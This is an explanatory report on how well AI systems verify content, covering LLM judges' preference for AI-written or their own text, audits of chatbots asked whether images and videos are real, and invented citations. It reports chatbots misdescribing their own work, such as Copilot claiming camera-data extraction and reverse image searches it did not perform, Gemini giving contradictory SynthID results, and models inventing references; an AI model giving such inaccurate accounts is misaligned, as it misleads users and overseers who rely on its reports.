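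*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found no such consistent bias in older search methods, which match keywords. Commercial search engines combine many signals and don't publish their rankings, so these results from research retrievers may not carry over to the search behind ChatGPT or Gemini. Source bias doesn't by itself make an answer false, since both versions of a passage have the same meaning. But it can let machine-written pages crowd out independent ones. This happened in the pool that Yu and colleagues built, although the machine-written pages there also imitated the style websites use to rank higher.

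### Whether models prefer AI text, or their own

A model choosing between two texts may favour the one that AI wrote. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models write descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films that already had human-written ones. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral's Mixtral and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each model then compared the human and AI descriptions of an item, in both orders, and chose which to recommend.

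When GPT-4 wrote the AI version, the models chose it for 89% of products, while people chose it for 36%. The gap was smaller for paper abstracts (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%), and there was practically no difference for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The preference for AI-written abstracts could also affect AI reviews of AI-written papers. The human figures are rough because only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, but the product gap is too wide to be explained by that alone. Choosing a product is different from judging whether a claim is true, so the result shows that the models prefer AI prose, but not that they find it more believable.

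Since the same five models wrote and chose, the data can also show whether each had a special liking for its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, split the share of choices that went to the AI version into parts:

share = overall average + appeal of the writer's text + chooser's liking for AI text + γ (only if writer and chooser are the same model)

Each model is paired once with its own text and four times with other models' texts, so γ is the average for the five own-text pairings minus the average for the other twenty. For products, γ is 78.8% − 77.5%, or 1.3 percentage points. It is −1.0 for papers, 5.4 for films, and 1.9 for all three together.

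To test whether the 1.9 points could be due to chance, Żatuchin recalculated γ for all 120 ways of deciding which chooser counts as "the same model" as each writer. Seventeen gave a result at least as large, so the data show no clear sign of self-preference. The test would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points, but could have missed one of two or three. OpenAI's two models didn't favour each other's text either.

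Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can repeat the calculation using Laurito and colleagues' public data. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The paper also cites two 2026 studies in which judges gave other models from their own family an extra 3 to 12 points, so a family effect remains possible.

Żatuchin reanalysed an older experiment with a very different result. Four models answered questions using two passages, one found by search and one written by a model. The models favoured their own passages by an extra 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes about a question repeats the answer the model would have given anyway, so the experiment can't separate a preference for a model's own style from agreement with its own answers. A verifier that retrieves a page written by its own model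 might likewise take a repetition of its own mistake for confirmation.

### When the preferred answer really is better

A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known correct answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others, and the team looked at the cases where exactly one answer was correct.

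Much of the judges' preference for their own answers was justified. When the strongest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer to a mathematics problem, they were right about 95% to 97% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

These figures don't conflict, because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 90 of 100 such cases, and it chooses its own answer in all 90. If it also chooses its own answer 86% of the time in the other ten, it does so 98.6 times in total and is right in 90 of them, or about 91%. A judge's preference for its own answers can therefore be justified in most cases even if the judge rarely spots its own mistakes.

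Even the 86% need not be favouritism. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve, the model may also fail to recognise the correct solution, no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then calculated

self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing the other model's wrong answer

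Roytburg and colleagues used 16 models to repeat four earlier studies of whether models favour their own answers. They compared how each judge treated its own wrong answers with how it treated other models' wrong answers, and about half of the results stayed statistically significant after this correction. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance of winning, 6.5 points lower than the chance it gave other models' wrong answers. Gemma 2 9B did favour itself on a test of general helpfulness, but the correction reduced the effect from 43.5 points to 22.9. Some models do favour their own answers, but the uncorrected figures exaggerate how much.

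The two teams also differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they first wrote out a long chain of reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter comparison, found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference. They could both be right if reasoning makes a judge better at finding errors in general without reducing its bias toward its own answers. Reasoning did harm in MISBELIEF, but that task differs from mathematics, where a model can check an answer by working it out. Qwen-turbo could not have worked out by reasoning alone whether a Chilean television station had interviewed some astronomers.

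### Whether different developers' models fail together

An obvious precaution is to use a verifier from a different developer than the generator's. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends something similar for judging AI systems, namely reserving one family of models for that job, but warns that the bias may persist because different models learn from overlapping data. The experiments vary in how far they cross company lines:

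| Study | Who wrote the text | Who judged it | Across developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba | Yes, except for the two OpenAI judges |
| Huang, Wu and colleagues | Models from seven developers | GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly |
| Xion and Nejdl | People and Llama 2 | Research retrievers | Mostly, but these are search tools, not chatbots |
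| Laurito and colleagues | People and five models from four developers | The same five models | Both across developers and on their own text |
| Chen and colleagues | The judge itself and seven other models | Models from three families | One answer in each pair is always the judge's own |
| Roytburg and colleagues | The judge itself or a substitute, and a rival | Models from several developers | Compares the judge's own answers with other models' |

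Laurito and colleagues' data support the warning about shared biases. All five models, from four companies, chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so a seller could have used OpenAI's model to write an advertisement that Meta's model was likely to choose.

However, a shared preference between two descriptions of the same product is not a shared error, because there is no correct choice. None of these studies reports how strongly errors correlate between models from different developers, which is needed to work out how much a second model's opinion adds. VEX-Bench compared ratings by judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but only on how an article looks. Ali's picture checks had correlations of at most 0.35, but most of them were specialised detectors, and chatbots that read the same web pages may well share more errors.

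The published figures for MISBELIEF limit how much the errors of GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-72B could overlap. With refined evidence, GPT-5 believed 74.4% of the hard claims and Qwen2.5-72B believed 83.2%. These add up to 157.6%, so at least 57.6% of the claims must have been believed by both models. The overlap would be 61.9% if the errors were independent, and it could be at most 74.4%. The correlation between the errors could therefore be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.77, and only the scores for individual claims could narrow that range.

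Whatever the exact value in that range, a verdict both models agreed on for these claims would be wrong more than 80% of the time. Both had read the same invented passages, so a second verifier would have helped only if it had looked for its own evidence.

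## Audits of chatbots asked whether pictures and video are real

The models tested on MISBELIEF couldn't look anything up, but the chatbots people use can usually search the web, and some can also call a watermark detector. In an audit of such a product, someone shows it pictures or videos of known origin, asks whether they are real and counts the wrong answers.

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos illustrating false claims that had already spread online. Sora adds a visible logo that moves around the frame, and the analysts used a free online tool to remove it from a copy of each video. They then uploaded both versions of every video to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each one.

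| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo | Tests in which it admitted it couldn't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% | 10% |

The two versions of each video differed in little except the logo, so the chatbots must have relied heavily on it. The logo also seemed to prompt more thorough searches for fact-checks. But it helps only if the chatbot knows what it means. Grok mistook one video with the logo, about Pakistan sending fighter jets to Iran, for a report by "Sora News", which doesn't exist. When a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old had no logo, ChatGPT and Gemini both told NewsGuard that news sources supported it.

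NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, because it didn't tell the user that the video was AI-made. This rule is harsh, since OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. "I can't tell" would have been an honest answer, but a chatbot that always gave it would have failed every test. The 2.5% figure may be more damaging for ChatGPT, because it rarely told users about a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges. Google replied that it had announced verification only for content from its own AI. That fits a smaller test in which Gemini recognised all five images from Google's Nano Banana Pro after NewsGuard had removed their watermarks. xAI didn't reply.

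The small sample makes the percentages imprecise. Gemini failed 31 of 40 trials, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 62% to 88% if the trials were independent. But the test used only 20 videos and asked two questions about each. If the two answers about a video nearly always passed or failed together, the test would amount to about 20 trials, and the interval would widen to 56–90%. NewsGuard also included no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly, as it would on MISBELIEF.

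### Answers before and after a fact-check

Full Fact tested claims that were already circulating instead of making its own fakes. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini about each claim before and after publishing a fact-check, as they did with the Ryanair picture. Full Fact reported in August that the trial had found 39 major errors in five months.

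Thirty-three of the 39 entries on the charity's list predate publication. Many cover several models, and together they contain 60 wrong answers: 23 from Grok, 9 from ChatGPT and 28 from the three Gemini models.

Only 14 of the 33 errors concern pictures or videos that someone had made with AI, edited or otherwise faked. In ten others, a model attached a photograph or footage to the wrong event, and in one it dismissed real footage as AI-made. Two involve scenes from a video game and a television drama, and the last six are about written claims. Even a perfect detector of AI images would have prevented fewer than half of the errors.

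Asking a second chatbot would not always have exposed the error. In 15 of the 33 cases on Full Fact's list, models from at least two companies were wrong about the same item. In 12 of these, two companies' models gave the same wrong answer, so a user who compared them would have seen the error confirmed. In the other three, the answers conflicted, which might have warned the user. For example, Grok mistook a traffic jam in Armenia for people fleeing Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook it for the Burning Man festival in Nevada. These counts aren't enough to calculate the correlation between the models' errors, because that also depends on how often both were right, and Full Fact listed only failures.

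The fact-checks often helped but didn't guarantee a correct answer. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to reject a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission, while two other Gemini models kept calling it real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, then denied that he was the mayor.

OpenAI objected to the use of links instead of files, and Google objected to the use of outdated models. Both objections apply to the whole trial. OpenAI also said that Full Fact had used the company's interface for software developers, which differs from what most ChatGPT users see. Full Fact had sampled several Gemini models because it couldn't tell which version people were using in the app. The most recent of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, appears in seven of the 33 entries, compared with ten for 2.5 Pro and eleven for 2.5 Flash.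 Older models may therefore have added to the errors, but they don't account for all of them.

Full Fact asked most questions only once or twice, so its trial can't show how much answers vary between users. An AI-generated video on X provided a natural test in June 2025, early in that month's war between Israel and Iran. The video supposedly showed the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, compares the replies.

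Before a community note (a correction written by X users) appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed the damage in Tel Aviv, and another 3% placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave contradictory replies within the same minute. If the replies were independent, and two users each asked once, there was a 43% chance (2 × 0.31 × 0.69) that Grok would confirm the damage to only one of them. In some replies, Grok cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to reject the video, but still treated the footage as real in some replies.

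DFRLab estimated that about 130,000 of the posts Grok published over four days concerned the conflict, and that almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the posts, so both estimates depend on one model's judgement of another's output.

### Genuine pictures called fake

A verifier can do as much harm by rejecting a real photograph as by accepting a fake one. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ten genuine photographs by professional news photographers to seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Each called at least one of the photographs AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). Some models gave different answers for a downloaded photograph and a screenshot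 of it, calling one real and the other AI-generated. Ten photographs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, so a result of six in ten is compatible with a rate from about 31% to 83%.

The Tow Center also asked where and when each photograph was taken and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. A reverse image search compares the picture itself with copies online and would have found most of this information quickly. The chatbots usually described the picture in words and searched for those words instead. As a result, o4-mini-high mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, since both had a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok said a flood in Valencia was in Venice because someone in the picture wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

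GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search. But it also labeled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated, on the grounds that a thorough search had found no copy in the news. By this reasoning, a search that failed for technical reasons would also count as evidence of forgery.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed 168 people, most of them children. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some accounts linked to the Iranian opposition abroad immediately called the picture AI-generated. An Indian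 lawyer wrote that the photograph showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, in a post that drew more than 600,000 views.

The photograph was genuine. *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026), by the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, matched the burial ground in pictures from the Iranian embassy to Minab's cemetery on Google Maps, and found that Reuters had distributed the photograph on 2 March. But *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (Factnameh, 2026) reports that when users asked Grok about images of the graves, it sometimes placed them in Jakarta, Indonesia, and at other times gave a different explanation. Grok may have got the Jakarta claim from posts like the lawyer's, or people may have got it from Grok.

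Factnameh and DW's *Fact check: Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) both found that Grok also attributed genuine footage of the damaged school to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Yet Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture, debunked by Full Fact, of parents leaning over body bags at the children's funeral. Grok needed better evidence about each picture, because making it more or less suspicious would not have fixed both errors.

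Similar errors had occurred in the summer of 2025. Grok dated photographs of a malnourished child in Gaza to 2016, though a journalist had taken them in July 2025, according to AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake* (2025). Social media users then repeated the wrong date as proof that the pictures were misleading. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, describes the same thing happening with a news agency's photograph of a girl pleading for food, which Grok placed in Iraq in 2014. None of these mistakes concerned whether the pictures were AI-generated, so correctly finding that they were not would not have corrected the dates and places.

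Calling a genuine picture fake can also harm the people in it. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money online to feed his family in Gaza, who spent hours defending himself against claims that he was an AI creation. His accusers had pointed to garbled lettering on his blanket, which is common on mass-produced textiles. They also discuss the "liar's dividend", a term from 2018 for the advantage that convincing fakes give to anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence. When a chatbot calls a genuine photograph fake, it creates the same advantage without anyone having to lie.

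### The picture of Elizaldy Co

In October 2025, many Filipinos were looking for Elizaldy "Zaldy" Co, a lawmaker who had resigned and was abroad while investigators examined corruption in flood-control projects. On 6 October, posts began to spread with pictures that seemed to show him on a street in Portugal, holding out a hand to block the camera. Some people searching for him asked AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, whether the image was real. The chatbot answered that the image was authentic, according to *AI's blind spot*, a report for the news agency AFP (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025).

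Google's own AI had made the pictures said to show Zaldy Co in Portugal. The Philippine fact-checking group VERA Files (2025), in *'Zaldy Co in Portugal' photo AI-GENERATED*, used a reverse image search to trace them to a Facebook group where enthusiasts trade prompts. A member had posted them there on 3 October with the full prompt, which asked for a rushed, blurred phone photograph of a man trying to avoid the camera. When VERA Files gave the prompt to Gemini, it produced a very similar picture. AFP then found the creator, a middle-aged web developer who said he had used Nano Banana, Gemini's image generator, "for fun". He added an "AI generated" label to his post after seeing how widely it had spread. By then, three of the posts without such a label had more than 21,000 shares.

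Google marks every image its AI generates, as Gowal and colleagues reported, so the picture should have carried a SynthID watermark when Nano Banana generated it. The watermark may have been damaged before the picture reached AI Mode, or AI Mode may never have checked for it. Google didn't answer AFP's questions. Either way, a missing watermark would not have justified the answer "authentic". AFP found a similar failure with a Gemini-made picture of a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, which both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified as genuine.

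A model has no memory of the pictures it has generated for other users. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise even a picture of two people laughing that it had made moments earlier.

### Three answers about one watermark

On 22 January 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the civil rights activist Nekima Levy Armstrong under arrest in Minnesota, looking composed. About half an hour later the White House posted the same scene, but with her in tears. The news site The Intercept wanted to know whether someone had used Google's AI to change the picture. Following Google's instructions, its reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version to Gemini and asked about SynthID.

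Gemini answered that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two files. It added that Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story on that basis, and a few hours later Google told the reporters that it couldn't reproduce the result. When the reporters asked Gemini again, it didn't mention SynthID, called the White House picture an authentic photograph, and described Levy Armstrong as "stoic", although the picture they asked about showed her crying. Less than an hour later, on a third attempt, Gemini answered that SynthID showed the image was not made with Google AI.

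The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes this sequence. The reporters hadn't kept the exact wording of their first prompt, but they gave Google the files so it could check its logs. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy, and later said it had nothing to add.

Gemini can send a file to SynthID's decoder, receive the result and write a sentence about it, but the user sees only the sentence. That sentence can be wrong even if the decoder works perfectly, because Gemini may send the wrong file, misstate the result or describe a check it never ran.

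When the Tow Center asked Copilot about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot said it had extracted the file's camera data, run the picture through three reverse image search engines and consulted US copyright records. The uploaded screenshot contained no camera data. Copilot wrongly concluded that "John Smith" had taken the photograph at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. A chatbot's detailed account of a method is therefore not evidence that it used that method.

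The White House case is less clear. The same file should have received the same score each time unless Google changed the decoder or its threshold that afternoon, so the contradiction probably arose somewhere between the decoder and the user. The second answer described the wrong picture, so it almost certainly didn't come from a check of the right one. An outsider can't tell whether the first or the third answer was mistaken. Either the picture carried a mark that the third answer missed, or it carried none and the first answer was a false alarm or made up. Google had no public detector at the time that could have settled the question without Gemini.

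There was never serious doubt that someone had altered the picture. Noem's version had appeared first, Levy Armstrong's lawyer had been at the arrest and said she wasn't crying, and the White House responded to questions with "The memes will continue." The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) kept that finding, but the site changed the article and its headline on 24 January to reflect the doubt about Google's tools. Forensic detection would not have helped much either, since most of the AI detectors The New York Times tried judged the altered picture real.

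### Fakes that a mark exposed

Direct checks for marks have had clear successes. In July 2026 a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. It was plausible because he had gone into hospital in June and had made few public appearances since. The fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in the image and identified it as AI-made, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Checks for SynthID had also exposed a fake picture of the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. In March they exposed one of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, lying under rubble, according to AAP FactCheck's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

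Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* reports that a SynthID watermark linked another fake to OpenAI's tools. Iran's footballers had held up school bags in March in memory of the dead in Minab, so a search for the event would have turned up genuine pictures and reports. A chatbot could easily have taken those as confirmation that the fake was real, but the watermark was in the image file itself.

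In Full Fact's trial, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash all called a fake picture of Iranians forming a human chain around a nuclear power plant real. Grok still did so after the charity had debunked it. The picture circulated when there were real reports of people gathering around bridges and power plants. By contrast, Full Fact's *Fake picture of human chain around Iranian power plant circulates online* points to the diamond in the corner, Gemini's visible watermark, and describes running the picture through Google's SynthID detector.

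Successes like these are weak evidence of how often a check will work, because fact-checkers write about a watermark when they find one. When eWeek's reporter tried a few new pictures, Gemini and OpenAI's checker each missed the other company's images, and OpenAI's also missed a screenshot of a picture made with ChatGPT.

### More recent models

Most of these audits used models that their developers have since replaced. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones in October 2026. It contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures from news reports, fact-checks and social media, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. A source had to document how each fake was made, and human reviewers checked the evidence. Unlike NewsGuard's and the Tow Center's tests, it measures both how often models mistake fakes for genuine pictures and how often the same models mistake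 genuine pictures for fakes.

Some of the fakes came as social media posts, with captions and logos around the picture. For 126 of these, the team also tested a version cropped to the picture itself. The table gives results for five of the eight general-purpose models:

| Model | AI pictures caught, out of all 600 (cropped) | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged | Caught among the 126 posts, whole | Caught among the 126 posts, cropped |
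|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 77.8% | 60.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.3% | 5.8% | 72.2% | 58.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 61.5% | 16.6% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 40.5% | 1.7% | 61.9% | 34.1% |

Gemini and GPT-5.6 now rarely call a genuine photograph fake, at least when it resembles the credited, well-documented ones in this collection, but they still miss many fakes. If 30% of the pictures are AI-made, as in the earlier examples, a verdict of "AI" from Gemini 3.8 Flash raises the probability that a picture is AI-made to 94%, and a verdict of "real" lowers it to 15%. For GPT-5.6 the figures are 91% and 21%. A verdict of "real" is therefore less reliable than a verdict of "AI", as it was with watermark checks, though it is somewhat more informative here.

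Cropping lowered detection rates because these models use everything in the frame. GPT-5.6 rejected a video still of a train when Sora's logo was visible, then accepted the same still as plausible news footage once the logo was cropped out. The eight models' average detection rate fell most, by 45 percentage points, for 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. These results repeat NewsGuard's finding from nine months earlier, this time with still pictures.

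Small edits were the hardest to detect. Twenty of the AI edits came with the original photograph, and on 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems in the study accepted both versions as real. In one pair, someone had erased two parked vehicles to suggest that a fire hazard was gone, and no system accepted the original and rejected the edit.

The results also help answer whether models from different developers fail together, which the experiments on judging models left open. The eight general-purpose models, from seven developers, missed an average of 48% of the fakes. If their errors were independent, at least six of the eight would miss the same picture about 12% of the time. This happened for 220 of the 600 pictures, or 37%. Some fakes are harder than others, and a second chatbot adds little on those. A specialised detector can add more. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten purely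 visual detectors missed, and one of those detectors caught 79 that Gemini missed. Combining systems also added their false alarms together, so only some pairings improved the overall result.

The team gave the models only the picture and a short prompt, so the results don't cover search, watermark checks or the consumer apps. Search could help with a fake that someone has already debunked. The models may also have seen some of these pictures in training, along with articles exposing them, which would make the benchmark easier than judging new fakes.

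### From audits to ordinary questions

An audit can show that a product fails in use, and sometimes why, but not how often it gives its users wrong answers, because auditors choose which items to test. NewsGuard used only fakes, the Tow Center used only genuine photographs, and Full Fact chose claims doubtful enough to need a fact-check.

GPT-5.6's overall error rate depends heavily on the share of fakes chosen for the test. Based on its error rates from *WildAIGC-Bench*, it would be wrong about 60% of the time if every picture were fake, 19% of the time if 30% were, and about 5% of the time if 5% were.

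For *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 verification requests that X users sent to Grok in January and February 2026. Only 5% of the requests Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, while 90% were about whether a stated fact was true. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% true, so ordinary questions involve a far more even mix of true and false posts than most audits do.

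The 5% is probably too low, because Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this" but not for "is this real" or "is this AI", which are more natural questions about a picture. Even 5% is about 1,500 answers in a 10% sample, which implies about 15,000 over two months from one chatbot on one platform.

Nobody verified Grok's verdicts across that whole collection, but Wack and Warren asked Perplexity's model to judge a sample of the posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, though the two models could make the same mistakes. Wack and Warren also cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked about. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. That is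 a much better result than in the audits, but the study covers claims of every kind. The fact-checkers' low agreement also means that many ordinary questions had no settled answer against which to score a chatbot.

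## Invented citations and the systems that check them

There is usually a definite answer to whether a cited paper exists, whereas professional fact-checkers often disagreed about the posts that users sent to Grok. This makes false references easier to trace from one model to another. A model invents a reference, a publication prints it, an index lists it, and a second model finds the listing and reports that the work exists. Two documented cases together cover all of these steps.

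Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature for the journal Nature, describe a reference to the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac's work that he didn't recognise. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, had notified him that a paper in the International Dental Journal cited him. The reference's title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it named Nature as the journal, and its DOI (the permanent identifier publishers give a work) didn't lead to the preprint. Google Scholar had apparently matched the reference to the preprint despite these errors. One of the dental paper's authors said the reference came from a ChatGPT suggestion and got into the draft by accident. The dental journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

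In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) describes the other case, a paper by "Williamson & Piattoeva" that doesn't exist, although two researchers with those names have published together on similar subjects. Google Scholar lists the paper with 43 citations. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create an entry from the wording in the citing papers and label it "[CITATION]". Such an entry has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it collects citations like any other.

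Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. ChatGPT answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a social media post exposing it, but its answer depended on the prompt. Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a chatbot is more likely to find a paper that cites the fake, or a library catalogue that has copied the Google Scholar entry, than the entry itself.

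It isn't clear that a model invented this reference. Some papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though Tay doubts the dates because the papers come from poor-quality sources. A person may have merged two real works by mistake.

### Three checks on a reference

A complete check covers whether the work exists, whether the reference describes it correctly, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Each of these lets some errors through:

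| Check | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | A work nobody wrote | A real work with the wrong authors or DOI, or an invented one that other papers have cited |
| Do the author, title, date and identifier match? | A reference assembled from parts of real ones | A real, correctly described work about something else |
| Does the work support the sentence? | A misrepresented source | A source that agrees with the sentence but is itself wrong |

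Naddaf and Quill cite an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health, with 176 references in all. Nearly 20% of the references were invented, and 45% of the others contained errors, often in the DOI. A check that each work exists would have passed about 80% of the references, and a check of the details only about 44%. Finding out how many of that 44% support the sentences that cite them would require reading the works.

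Invented references can be hard to spot by eye. Nature's feature reproduces one that names a real psychologist and two of her real co-authors, with a plausible volume and page range and a DOI that begins like others from the same journal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that real people named as authors in invented references have published 69% more than authors in comparable genuine references. A reader who recognises an author's name may be less inclined to look the paper up.

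Some academic search tools make invented references almost impossible. Tay explains that they can give every stored passage an identifier and have the model write only that identifier after a sentence. Ordinary software then confirms that the identifier is in the database and replaces it with the stored reference. The model never writes an author or title, so it can't make one up, but it can still attach a real paper to a claim the paper doesn't make. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invented works and describe detecting it reliably as an open problem.

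### How many references are invented

In the largest count of invented citations, Zhao and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles. Even before chatbots, some titles had no match because of typing errors or obscure sources. The team subtracted this earlier rate and attributed the excess to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Projecting to the end of the year, the team estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method estimates a total but can't identify which unmatched references are invented.

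A team at Columbia University identified invented references one by one in an audit published in the Lancet. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team found 4,046 among 97.1 million references in PubMed Central. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

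Both teams found a steep rise, but their rates for the same library differ by a factor of about 20. At the end of 2025 the Columbia team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. The Columbia team started from each reference's identifier and filtered out doubtful cases, so it may have missed invented references that had no identifier. Zhao and colleagues counted every additional unmatched title, which would include real works if authors had begun citing more sources that the databases lack.

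Smaller studies report the share of publications affected. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all the papers from three conferences on language technology. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built a free tool, RefChecker, and applied it to four conferences on machine learning and security. RefChecker counts a reference as invented if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues looked for references they couldn't verify in papers on AI in education and related fields.

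Two counts relied on companies that sell reference checks and therefore benefit if the problem looks large. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the results of GPTZero's scan of NeurIPS conference papers. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, whose software ranked a random sample of publications by how suspicious their references looked. Nature's journalists then checked the top 100 by hand.

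| Count | Publications examined | Share with an invented reference | Did a seller of checks take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers, nearly 18,000 over two years | 0.3% in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 | No |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers, 2025 | About 5% had at least two | No |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 NeurIPS papers, 2025 | 1.1% (53 papers) | Yes |
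| Naddaf and Quill | Just over 4,000 publications from five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% (65) | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | More than 3,200 papers, 2023–2025 | 2.2% (69), counting any they couldn't verify | No |
| CIDRAP, on the Columbia audit | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.2% | No |

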